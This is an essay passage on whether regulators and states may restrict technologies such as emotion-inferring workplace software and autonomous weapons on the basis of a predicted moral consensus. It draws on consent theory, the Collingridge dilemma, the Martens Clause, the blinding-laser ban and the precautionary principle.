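# Acting on expected moral consensus before there is evidence of harm

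## What it means to act on a judgment the public has not yet made

Governments and companies sometimes restrict a technology because they expect the public to condemn it later, although nobody has yet shown that it does harm and public opinion about it has not settled. They are relying on an anticipated moral consensus, which is a broad public moral judgment that does not exist yet but that someone expects to form. Early action is a restriction or safeguard adopted before there is proof of harm and before opinion has settled. Philosophers, lawyers and students of technology policy disagree about whether such a forecast can justify early action and about who may act on it. Much of the current argument concerns artificial intelligence, but it draws on older writing about consent, political authority and the control of technology.

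Suppose a labour regulator is considering a ban on software that infers workers' emotions from their faces, voices and typing. Call centres have begun to buy it. She has no study showing that it makes anyone ill or causes anyone to lose a job unfairly, and most workers have no firm view of it because most have never encountered it. But she expects that within ten years people will find it intolerable for an employer to track how they feel. The European Union already prohibits most uses of such software at work, but her country has no rule on it. May she ban it now?

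Her reasoning contains three claims: that people will come to judge the software intolerable, that their future judgment gives somebody a reason to act today, and that she has the standing to act on that reason. Each can be false while the others are true. The first, a forecast, is false if workers get used to the software, or come to dislike it without thinking it wrong. If the public turns against the software because of a false rumour, the forecast is true but gives nobody a reason to act. She lacks standing if parliament gave her power over workplace hazards but kept questions of dignity for itself, and the decision then belongs to parliament even if her other two claims are true. A good poll or historical analogy can support only the forecast.

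Early action is easily confused with following present opinion, preventing harm, or imposing one's own moral view. If seventy per cent of workers already condemned the software, the regulator would be following majority opinion and would need no forecast. If a trial showed that the software made staff anxious, she would be acting on harm, which even John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century liberal who argued for strict limits on interference, accepted as a ground for it. Imposing her own moral view is harder to tell apart from early action. A regulator who finds the software degrading will readily believe that everybody else will eventually agree, and then the forecast adds no independent support to her view. One way to check is to ask whether she would drop the ban if she learned that people would come to accept the software while understanding what it does. If she would keep the ban anyway,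 her decision does not depend on the forecast.

### Evidence, authorisation and warning

If the forecast is sound, it might support acting for quite different reasons, and it matters which of them the regulator has in mind.

The public's future judgment may be evidence of what is right, because in ten years people will have worked under the software, or watched others do so, and will know things that the regulator does not. If she can predict what better-informed people will conclude, she has some reason to adopt their judgment now, just as a physician who knew what tomorrow's scan would show need not wait for it. Law already gives a role to public conscience, meaning shared moral conviction about what is right. The Martens Clause, a treaty provision, keeps people in war under the protection of custom, humanity and public conscience where no specific rule applies. But a predicted change in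 opinion is evidence only if it will happen because people learn something, rather than through fashion or fatigue. If the regulator can already name the considerations that will persuade people, she can argue from those directly, without the forecast. Otherwise she is deferring to a judgment whose grounds she cannot examine.

Alternatively, the public's expected approval may serve as authorisation to act now. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave this idea its usual form in *Paternalism*, an essay of the early 1970s. Parents restrict children who cannot yet judge their own interests, and Dworkin described this as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise. He called this recognition "future-oriented consent" and used it to limit parental power to what the child will come to see as correct. For adults, he looked for consent given beforehand.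 Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast before he hears the Sirens, and voters agree to a system of government whose elected representatives may protect them in certain limited ways. Dworkin compared the voters' agreement to an insurance policy. Because it names no specific measures, he thought it close to a blank cheque and therefore in need of carefully defined limits. The workers in the regulator's case are adults, so on Dworkin's argument her authority would have to come from what voters have already empowered her to do.

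Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argued that approval after an act can have the same moral effect as approval before it. On his account, consenting to an act means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any right to press charges or claim compensation, and a person can do this before or after the act. Being glad of the outcome is different from consenting. If a prankster throws a bag into a river and a poisonous scorpion happens to have just crawled into it, the owner can be glad of the result and still demand payment for the ruined bag. Critics had objected that later consent may never come, because the person might die first. Chwang replied that prior consent can also be missing, since a surgeon may have excellent grounds for believing that a patient consented when the patient did not. He concluded that reasonable expectation of consent is enough either in both cases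 or in neither. Critics had also objected that the act itself may produce the approval, as brainwashing does. Chwang conceded more to this objection. He accepted that approval does not count if it bypasses a person's reasoning, and he left others to work out exactly which causes of approval are proper.

Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, rejects the idea with an example fairly close to the regulator's case. A patient agrees to surgery to restore the function of his broken nose but refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting how patients will feel about their results, does the cosmetic work anyway. The patient wakes up, loves his new nose and says he would have agreed had he known. Sun holds that the surgeon still seriously wronged him, and this seems right, since correctly predicting the patient's approval did not authorise the work.

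Sun's argument concerns serious interference with people's bodies, and she allows that other norms may govern property, so it does not fully apply to a ban on a product. But it still matters whether there is time to ask. In Chwang's most persuasive case, taken from Mill, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. The surgeon had time to ask and got an answer. A regulator looking ten years ahead also has time to ask, so she is closer to the surgeon's position. Consent is also personal. If most people come to welcome the ban, they can waive their own complaints, but not those of the vendor whose business she closed or the worker who would have accepted the monitoring for higher pay. Authorisation therefore supports early action much less strongly than evidence does.

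A forecast can also serve as a warning. A company may expect boycotts and lawsuits, and an agency may expect parliament to blame it for inaction. These are real prudential reasons, but they have no bearing on legitimacy, which is the standing to make a decision that others have reason to accept even when they disagree with it. A warning is just as useful when the predicted judgment is a bad one. A restaurant owner in a segregated town who expected to lose trade if he served black customers had an accurate warning, but it gave nobody a reason to accept his refusal to serve them. An actor can also respond to a warning by buying insurance or hiring lobbyists, which does not address whether the software is wrong. Evidence and authorisation at least give people who disagree some reason to accept a decision, either because it is probably right or because it is in some sense their own. If a backlash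 would itself injure people, that injury counts, but only as an ordinary predicted harm.

### The dilemma of control and its moral version

The standard argument against waiting comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and author of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His argument, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that when society can still control a technology, it does not know enough about the harmful consequences to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that little is known early on because a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only as people build it into products, deploy it at scale and arrange social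 and economic life around it. The labour regulator would have to deal with a few vendors today, but in ten years pay scales and promotion rules might be based on the software's scores.

The dilemma is a reason to act early, but it is less clearly a reason for a ban, and Collingridge himself proposed a different remedy. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, in which he asked for decisions that people could correct rather than for better predictions. That meant keeping a range of technical options open, managing how entrenched any one of them became, and making experts less dogmatic. He preferred a system of many small units to one of a few large, specialised units because it leaves more room to change course. On this view, the regulator has good reason to stop employers from becoming dependent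 on the software, for instance through licences that expire, but a permanent ban needs further argument.

Collingridge was concerned with ignorance of a technology's consequences. People can also be ignorant of how they will later judge a technology, because technologies alter the values by which people judge them. Philosophers call this techno-moral change, and often cite the contraceptive pill. *The technology triad* (Hopster and Maas, 2023) recounts that activists promoted the pill for social and moral reasons, but by cutting the link between sex and pregnancy it made way for shifts in sexual morality far beyond what they had expected. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel add the early pregnancy test and brain death as examples, and argue that such changes are disruptive because they create moral uncertainty, in which people no longer know how their old standards apply. Once ventilators could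 keep a body going after the brain had stopped, for instance, doctors and families had to decide whether the patient was dead, a question that had scarcely arisen before.

Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, restate the Collingridge dilemma as a problem about values. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows how it will affect the values people will later use to evaluate it, and once that is clear, the technology is hard to steer. They find speculative scenarios of future morality too unreliable, and they fault the rival approach, which treats the introduction of a technology as a social experiment to regulate along the way, for giving up on anticipation. They propose instead to study how values change as people respond to a technology. They examined online discussions of Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, to see how people were giving privacy new meanings in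 response to it. They describe this as a modest form of anticipation. It can detect the direction in which a value is moving now, but it falls well short of predicting the judgment people will reach in ten years.

Hopster and Maas argue that regulation can redirect the way a value develops, and their example is the effect of the European Union's data protection regulation on the value of privacy. If they are right, there is no single future judgment for the regulator to forecast, because her own decision may change it. If the software spreads, workers may come to regard emotional monitoring as an ordinary part of having a job, but if she bans it, they may come to regard it as unthinkable, partly because of the ban. A forecast of condemnation has to specify which of these outcomes it assumes, and using a forecast that assumes the ban to justify the ban is circular. It is also unclear which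 future public would be better placed to judge. People who have lived with the software will have experience of it, but it will have helped form their values, while people under the ban will have escaped that influence but will know the software only by reputation.

### Legitimacy and paternalism

A regulator with a good forecast and a good reason for the ban may still lack the right to impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes descriptive from normative legitimacy. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if people believe that it is. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if its power or authority meets some standard of justification. A prediction that people will one day be content with the ban is about what they will believe, so it does not show that the regulator had the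 right to impose the ban at the time.

Legitimacy also differs from justice. John Rawls thought legitimacy was a weaker standard, so an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. Philip Pettit thought a state that imposes a just order in an improper way can lack legitimacy for that reason. A regulator's ban on emotion-inferring software could therefore be the correct policy even if she had no right to impose it. How much foresight can add to her legitimacy depends on the theory. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate when people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by using their own judgment, so real foresight might help make a regulator legitimate. John Locke based political authority on the consent of those subject to it, so being right early would give her no authority that they had not granted.

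Opponents of early action often call it paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines this as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, only because one believes it will promote that person's own welfare, interests or values. Whether the regulator's ban fits this definition depends on the workplace. If employers impose the software on unwilling staff, the ban protects workers from other people and is not paternalistic. If some workers would freely accept the software, the ban overrides their choice for their own good and also restricts vendors and employers, which Dworkin calls impure paternalism.

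Dworkin also describes a case between these, a law that limits the working week to forty hours. Each worker may gain by working longer while the others keep to the limit, although all of them would prefer that everybody kept to it. The law then enforces the workers' own judgment of their interests, so it is not paternalistic. Emotional monitoring may well have the same structure, since a worker who refuses it could lose the job to one who accepts it. But Dworkin's reasoning requires that the people concerned already recognise the benefit, and they do not yet recognise it when a consensus is only expected.

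The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes paternalism from legal moralism, the view that the state may prohibit conduct because it is wrong, even if it hurts no one. A ban based on expected moral condemnation, without evidence of harm, looks more like legal moralism on behalf of a future public than paternalism. The regulator would then have to defend enforcing morality as such, and her concern for the workers' welfare would be irrelevant.

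All of this applies more strongly to regulators than to developers. Regulators can penalise vendors who disobey them, and on Rawls's view legitimacy is about the justification of such coercive power. A company that declines to sell emotion-inferring software is making a decision about its own product and coerces nobody. It may act on its own moral view, or merely on a fear of lawsuits, without having to show that the public has authorised it. This difference is weaker when customers have no alternative supplier. If most workplace software in a country relies on one firm's model, and the firm prevents the model from assessing emotions, the effect on employers and workers there will be much like that of a ban, although they had no vote on it and cannot appeal to a court.

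## The case from public conscience: the Martens Clause

The labour regulator would have trouble finding a law that requires her to consult the public's sense of right and wrong, but the law of war has contained one, the Martens Clause, since 1899. Campaigners rely on it when they ask states to ban autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision. Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018) gives the fullest statement of their argument, which is probably the best legal argument for acting on public conscience before a technology has done harm.

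### A compromise at The Hague

Delegates to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 could not agree about civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. Ticehurst (1997) recounts in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* that the large military powers wanted to treat them as irregulars whom the occupier could execute, while smaller states wanted them to count as lawful combatants. Fyodor Martens, a jurist and the Russian delegate, read out a declaration that broke the deadlock, and the conference put it in the preamble to its convention on land warfare. Under the declaration, people would remain protected, "until a more complete code of the laws of war is issued", by principles that come from the usages of civilised nations, the laws of humanity and "the requirements of the public conscience". The Belgian delegate, who had objected to some of the draft provisions, then voted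 for them. The legal scholar Rotem Giladi, quoted by Human Rights Watch, however, thinks Martens was using humanitarian language to present the interests of an expanding Russian empire.

States later used the clause well beyond the dispute that produced it. In the 1949 Geneva Conventions it protects people when a state withdraws from the treaties. In 1977 diplomats moved it out of the preamble and into the first article of Additional Protocol I, which extends the protection of civilians. For cases that no treaty covers, the article names three sources of protection: "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

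The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets these treaties, gave two reasons in its commentary for repeating the clause. No code is complete, so nobody should infer that a treaty allows whatever it leaves out. The principles should also continue to apply whatever new situations or technologies appear. The point about technology makes the clause attractive to people who oppose a weapon that the diplomats of 1977 had never imagined.

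### What the clause permits

Judges, governments and scholars still disagree about what the Martens Clause does. Suppose an army buys a drone that chooses its own human targets. No treaty mentions such drones, and most people who hear about them are appalled.

On the narrow reading, the clause is only a reminder that customary international law still applies. Custom consists of what states generally do out of a sense of legal obligation, so a lawyer who takes this view will study state practice and ignore the revulsion. On the moderate reading, the revulsion can settle a doubtful point in an existing rule. For example, armies must already distinguish civilians from fighters. If it is unclear whether a commander can meet that duty by leaving the choice to software, the lawyer should prefer the interpretation that fits public conscience, but she cannot create a new prohibition. Only the broad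 reading allows her to conclude that the drone is unlawful simply because public conscience condemns it.

The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took the moderate view that humanity and conscience serve as "fundamental guidance" for interpreting international law in cases of doubt. Theodor Meron, a scholar of humanitarian law who later became an international judge, thought the moral force of the clause's language best explained its influence and made up for its vague legal content.

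The disagreement came before the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, when it considered whether international law allows the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Russia argued that the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had completed the code Martens anticipated, making his clause redundant. Ticehurst rejects this because the diplomats of 1977 gave the clause a more prominent place. Britain accepted that the lack of a treaty ban does not make a weapon lawful, but insisted that anyone who calls it unlawful must point to a rule of customary law.

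In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of war, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival was at stake. The court had no doubt that the Martens Clause still applied and called it "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", but did not explain how to use it.

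Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen took the broad view in his dissent. The court had accepted that the clause is itself a rule of conduct, and he could not see what conduct it governed if it merely pointed to rules that existed without it. He also thought that Belgium's change of vote in 1899 made sense only if the delegates believed the clause gave real protection. Human Rights Watch adds that lawyers should give every term in a treaty some meaning, and that treating humanity and conscience as mere parts of custom gives those terms none. These are good arguments against the narrow reading, but they support the broad one much less, because Cassese's view also gives humanity and conscience a role, as guides to interpretation.

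Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer, objected that public conscience is too vague to support a separate rule of law. Ticehurst defends the broad reading on the ground that states control the alternatives. A state can refuse to ratify a treaty and can opt out of a custom while it is forming, and the United States told the court that no custom on nuclear weapons could arise over the objections of the nuclear states. If public conscience has no legal force, the states that own a weapon decide whether the law will ever forbid it. This is a good reason to want a source of law that they do not control. But Ticehurst also calls the dictates of public conscience an objective test, which is hard to accept. He himself complains that opposing states each claimed natural law for their side in the past, and they can do the same with public conscience.

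### The argument against autonomous weapons

*Heed the Call*, which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, says that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Because existing law covered such weapons only in general terms, the report argues that the Martens Clause applied to them. It also argues that they would violate the principles of humanity, because humane treatment requires compassion and judgment about particular situations, and machines would lack both. Its further argument, from dignity, would hold even if the technology improved, since a weapon that never hit a civilian by mistake would still kill people without understanding what a human life is worth.

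The organisation's last argument was from public conscience. As evidence, it cited majorities in several surveys, a letter from more than twenty Nobel Peace Prize laureates, a declaration by more than 160 religious leaders, an open letter signed by over 3,500 scientists, and statements by governments. It concluded that states should act in advance to prohibit the development, production and use of the weapons.

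The evidence is weaker than the length of the list suggests. Human Rights Watch co-founded and coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and two organisations involved in the laureates' letter sat on the campaign's steering committee, so several of these items come from a single movement. Among governments, only 26 supported a ban by July 2018, although more than a hundred wanted a legally binding instrument of some kind. Human Rights Watch found an "emerging consensus" by counting the states that wanted to preserve human control over the use of force, reasoning that requiring such control amounts to banning weapons that lack it. But governments can agree on the phrase "human control" and disagree about how much control it requires, and the small number that supported a ban suggests that many did disagree.

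Peter Asaro, a philosopher of science and technology, uses the clause in a more promising way. The title of his 2016 essay on robotic weapons includes the phrase *jus nascendi*, meaning law in the process of being born. He thinks the clause invites "moral reflection" on the role humanity and conscience should play in making new humanitarian law. To find out what conscience requires, he would look to the public forums where states and individuals try to put it into words, and to scholarship, art and collective action. On this account, conscience gives states a reason to negotiate a treaty, which can supply the precision that Greenwood found missing, and nobody has to show that the clause already contains a finished prohibition. The ICRC similarly observed in 2018 that concerns about humanity and conscience had led states to negotiate treaties on particular weapons, though it did not settle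 whether the clause is a binding yardstick or an ethical guideline.

The Martens Clause seems to me to support acting quickly, but not bypassing consent.

Ticehurst points out that moral standards can form well before the law reflects them, because the international system has no legislature. A government that waits for settled custom is waiting on the practice of the states that are building the weapon. If it presses for a treaty instead, it has to win those states' consent, so it does not impose a predicted moral consensus on them. But a treaty does not bind a state that refuses to join it.

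### A conscience that exists and one still forming

All these arguments assume that public conscience changes before the law does. An argument from an expected moral consensus has to assume more, because the public conscience it appeals to does not exist yet.

The wording of the clause gives little support for acting on an expected moral consensus. Under it, people "remain" protected by its principles, which suggests that those principles are already in force, and nobody can obey a dictate of public conscience before it has been issued. The 1899 version mentions a more complete code to come, but not any future improvement in public conscience.

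Defenders of a more flexible reading can cite the ICRC's commentary, which calls the clause a "dynamic factor". Shahabuddeen thought the clause's content should change with warfare and with what the international community will tolerate. Australia told the court in the nuclear case that such weapons were "no longer compatible" with public conscience, which implies that they might once have been. So a court in 2036 could condemn a weapon that a court in 2026 had allowed. But each court would be applying the public conscience of its own time rather than predicting how it will change.

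Counting forecasts of moral opinion would also be unfair on the broad reading, under which the clause can make the use of a weapon unlawful, because an officer cannot check her conduct against a judgment that nobody has reached. The moderate reading has a milder version of the same problem, since she has to choose between two interpretations for reasons she can know at the time. Asaro's approach avoids the problem because a new treaty governs conduct only after it enters into force. Its negotiators may therefore consider where moral opinion seems to be heading, as any legislator may.

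Human Rights Watch goes further and asks governments to voice their opposition "in order further to develop the existing public conscience". Persuading people is legitimate, but a campaign that cites public conscience as its authority while also trying to develop it is partly producing its own evidence. If opinion hardens because governments declared that it should, it is not independent evidence that they were right. The labour regulator faced the same difficulty, because her ban might itself lead workers to find emotional monitoring unthinkable.

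### The ban on blinding lasers

States banned blinding laser weapons in advance, partly on grounds of conscience. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held expert meetings on battlefield lasers, some of which could permanently blind soldiers. Louise Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer, told a round table in 1991 that states might restrict a weapon for policy reasons and should pay particular attention to the criteria in the Martens Clause. Another participant took public conscience to mean what people see as inhumane or socially unacceptable, and several speakers at the meetings put weapons designed to blind in that category. The ICRC appealed to the "conscience of humanity" and ran a publicity campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War.

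The decision on whether to ban blinding lasers belonged to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. At the treaty's first review conference, in autumn 1995, the UN Development Programme called blinding lasers "abhorrent to the conscience of humanity". Chile hoped the conference could prohibit inhumane technologies before anyone had to remedy the misery they caused. States adopted Protocol IV, which bans the weapons, on 13 October 1995, and it came into force in July 1998. When the European Parliament urged governments to ratify the protocol, it condemned deliberate blinding in the words of the Martens Clause.

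States acted before blinding lasers had come into general use, but they relied on an old moral judgment. People who saw the photographs of gassed soldiers could think it cruel to blind someone deliberately without knowing anything about lasers. The experts had to predict what the weapon would do, and they could then apply a conviction that people already held. A sceptic might reply that soldiers may lawfully kill one another, so it was far from obvious that the public would object to a weapon that only blinds them. If so, the experts were partly guessing at public opinion in 1991, though they were guessing about reactions to an injury that anyone can imagine.

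The ban also required armies to give up little. Protocol IV forbids only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and it exempts incidental blinding from the lawful use of lasers, for example against optical equipment. Armies could keep their range-finders and target-markers, and they had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier. This probably helped bring about the agreement as much as the appeals to conscience did.

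Autonomous weapons have few of these advantages. Human Rights Watch concedes in a footnote that blinding lasers were a specific type of weapon, while autonomous weapons form a broad class, and argues that this makes a ban more pressing. That may be so, but it also makes a ban harder to draft. Autonomy is a way of operating many different weapons, and a software change might be enough to turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. Campaigners also have no equivalent of the photographs, because a wound looks the same whether a person or a machine chose the target. A state would also give up more military advantage by accepting a ban, since supporters expect autonomous weapons to spare its soldiers and react faster than human operators can.

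A narrower prohibition would be closer to the laser ban. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Many people already seem to believe that a machine should not pick out a human being to kill, and at least the first ban would rest on that conviction.

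### Finding out what public conscience requires

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has argued against autonomous weapons, and there are polls that support his position. But in a 2017 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, he gave several reasons not to infer public conscience from polls. The relevant public is the whole world, and nobody can reliably find out what most of it thinks. Answers change with the wording of the question. Few respondents knew enough about the weapons, which were then mostly hypothetical. And opinion can shift quickly and radically, so if law simply followed it, nobody could be sure what the law was. That last objection is especially damaging to a forecast of moral consensus, which also has to account for future shifts.

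Human Rights Watch shares some of these doubts and gives more weight to experts, who have thought about the question for longer. Sparrow distrusts the experts as well, because people with credentials in the ethics of new weapons tend to be citizens of the powerful states developing them, and many have close ties to the military. He fears they will be too permissive. The experts in *Heed the Call* have the opposite slant, since they came forward to oppose the weapons, so neither group is a fair sample of informed opinion.

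Governments' views may be no better a guide to public conscience than public opinion is. Shahabuddeen looked for public conscience in resolutions of the UN General Assembly, which in 1983 had condemned nuclear war as "contrary to human conscience and reason". But the Assembly was not unanimous, and governments' votes also reflect many considerations besides conscience. Meron suggested consulting both public and governmental opinion, because either can be immoral and each offers some check on the other.

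Sparrow distinguishes "the conscience of the public", which is the sum of individual opinions, from "the public conscience", which is what people conclude after deliberating together. He takes the dictates of public conscience to be the conclusions of open and inclusive deliberation, at many levels and in as broad a community as possible. Following theorists of deliberative democracy, he argues that people who want to convince others must give them reasons, and that this moves them away from narrow self-interest and towards the common good. Confidence in the conclusion should grow as people with more varied perspectives take part. Sparrow thinks this account supports the broad reading of the clause, because it gives public conscience a more definite content and some moral authority. He does not claim that deliberation has already condemned autonomous weapons, and he regards his own arguments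 against them as a small contribution to that deliberation.

His account is attractive, but it makes acting on a forecast hard to justify. If public conscience is the outcome of deliberation, there is nothing to obey until people have deliberated, and even a confident prediction of the outcome can't replace that process, just as predicting a verdict can't replace a trial. The account also leaves open who may declare the deliberation over, since a worldwide conversation, unlike a citizens' panel, has no closing date.

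The account gives some support to temporary measures. Sparrow warns that entrenched material interests can distort deliberation, and a technology that spreads widely creates such interests. A moratorium could keep the question open, which is close to Collingridge's call for decisions that people can correct.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have debated autonomous weapons since 2013, mostly among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin that year. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations at the conference. The campaign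 Stop Killer Robots gave its own tally of support halfway through the week, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. It counts 130 supporters worldwide, which must include states outside the convention, since the convention has only 128 parties, and about a dozen opponents.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to two EU diplomats cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

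Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. He writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account is detailed. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By the last night, the proposal was for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

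States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, but they have not settled whether it will be binding. A group of government experts will report in 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward in a release that appears in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Three days later its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should take the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

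The adopted text does not measure public conscience. Any one party to the convention can block a decision, so the text reflects what the least willing state would accept. The majority's position is also an imperfect measure, because a government with no prospect of building autonomous weapons gives up little by banning them. Opponents of a ban, meanwhile, have an obvious military interest in refusing it.

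The talks offer a rough check on the consensus that Human Rights Watch saw emerging in 2018, when it hoped states would finish a treaty by the end of 2019. Support for binding rules appears to have grown since then, but several of the states best placed to build the weapons still refuse them. The time for acting early is also running out. Activists say that drones able to strike targets on their own have already been used in a few conflicts, ABC News reports, although no army has deployed them widely. As such drones spread, governments will need forecasts less because they will be able to see what the weapons do.

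### Borrowing the clause for civilian AI

The Martens Clause has no legal force outside armed conflict, so the labour regulator cannot cite it. Whether she can borrow its reasoning depends on how she interprets it.

The broad reading fits civilian life badly. International law needs to draw on conscience partly because it has no legislature to fill its gaps, whereas a national parliament can pass a law when moral opinion changes. Liberal legal systems also let people do whatever the law does not forbid. A regulator who based new prohibitions directly on public conscience would reverse that rule, and software vendors could not know in advance what she would prohibit.

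The clause also restrains people who use force, on behalf of people who have no say in how they use it. Nobody relies on it to stop civilians from doing something they want to do. Some civilian uses of AI are similar, such as a welfare office that secretly scores claimants or an employer who imposes emotional monitoring on staff who cannot afford to leave. Banning these uses restrains the stronger party, much as the clause does. The comparison fails for a worker who would accept monitoring for higher pay, because a ban would also stop that worker from doing something they want to do.

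Cassese's moderate reading is easier to transfer. Employment and data protection law contain open terms, such as fairness and dignity, that officials have to interpret. Where two interpretations are equally plausible, a regulator has some reason to choose the one that fits a moral conviction people already share. But most workers in her country have no firm view of emotion-inferring software, so she has no shared conviction to appeal to. She can still follow Asaro's account by taking her concern to parliament, publishing her reasons and letting people argue about them before anyone makes the law.

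## The case from precaution

When the labour regulator takes her concern about emotion-inferring software to parliament, somebody will ask what harm the software has done. She has no study to cite, and she can't appeal to public conscience while most workers have no view. She might answer that governments often act against a danger before anyone has proved it, relying on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. Since the 1980s governments have written the principle into agreements on ozone-destroying chemicals, biodiversity and climate change. It is the most developed argument for acting before harm is proved, so it matters whether it also supports acting before the public has formed a moral judgment.

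### Rio and Wingspread

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, states may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. Principle 15 does little more than rule out that reason for delay. It does not specify how much evidence a state needs, which measure it should choose, or who has to prove what. A state can still refuse to act because the threat is minor or because every remedy costs too much.

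In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a more demanding version. The text is in the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* from the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy group. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm is serious or irreversible, and does not mention cost. Under it, precautionary measures "should be taken" even if science has not fully established some of the causal links, and the proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof. In a commentary that March, *The Precautionary Principle* (1998), SEHN contrasted this with placing the burden on victims or potential victims.

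Under Principle 15, the regulator can act without proof of harm, but she still has to identify a serious threat and find a cost-effective measure. Under the Wingspread version, the vendor has to make the case for the software. How hard that is depends on what the vendor must show. No company could prove that its software will never distress anyone, but many could run a six-month trial and report whether sick leave went up.

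The Wingspread version also sets procedural requirements, which its admirers tend to quote less often. The process must be "open, informed and democratic", include the people who may be affected, and examine the full range of alternatives. Principle 10 of the Rio Declaration similarly calls for the participation of all concerned citizens. A regulator who shifted the burden of proof to vendors and then banned the software on her own authority would be applying the principle selectively.

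Neither text settles what kind of response precaution calls for. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (2003) distinguishes four versions, following the lawyer Richard Stewart. The mildest is only that uncertainty does not rule out regulation. The second adds a margin of safety, keeping an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires the best available technology unless the operator can show that there is no appreciable risk. The strictest prohibits the activity unless the operator can show this. For emotion-inferring software, a margin of safety might mean a cap on monitored hours, and best available technology might mean deleting the recordings at the end of each shift. Somebody who argues for a ban "on precautionary grounds" is therefore defending only the strictest and most expensive version.

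### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle. He calls them a truism, though a useful one, since nearly a fifth of Americans had told pollsters that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. He objects to the strong version, which requires regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this rule gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing, whereas critics usually object that it is too expensive.

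Sunstein illustrates this with a US proposal to cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The cut would cost over $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save ranged from about five a year to more than a hundred. Strong precaution seems to require the lower limit. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water systems and lead people to dig private wells, where arsenic levels could be far higher. The lower limit therefore also carries a possible risk to health, so strong precaution rules out both limits. Sunstein finds the same pattern in nuclear power, where a ban may mean burning more coal, and in drug approval, where long testing keeps both bad and good medicines from patients.

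Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people still think the principle can guide their decisions. People feel losses more keenly than gains they never had, assume that nature is more benign than technology, and notice hazards that come easily to mind, so they take precautions against the one risk they are looking at. The regulator could easily make this mistake. She can picture a call-centre worker who loses a bonus because the software scored her as sad, but she is less likely to picture the supervisors who will listen in on calls if the software disappears, or the exhausted worker who will go unnoticed without it.

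### Gardiner and Steel

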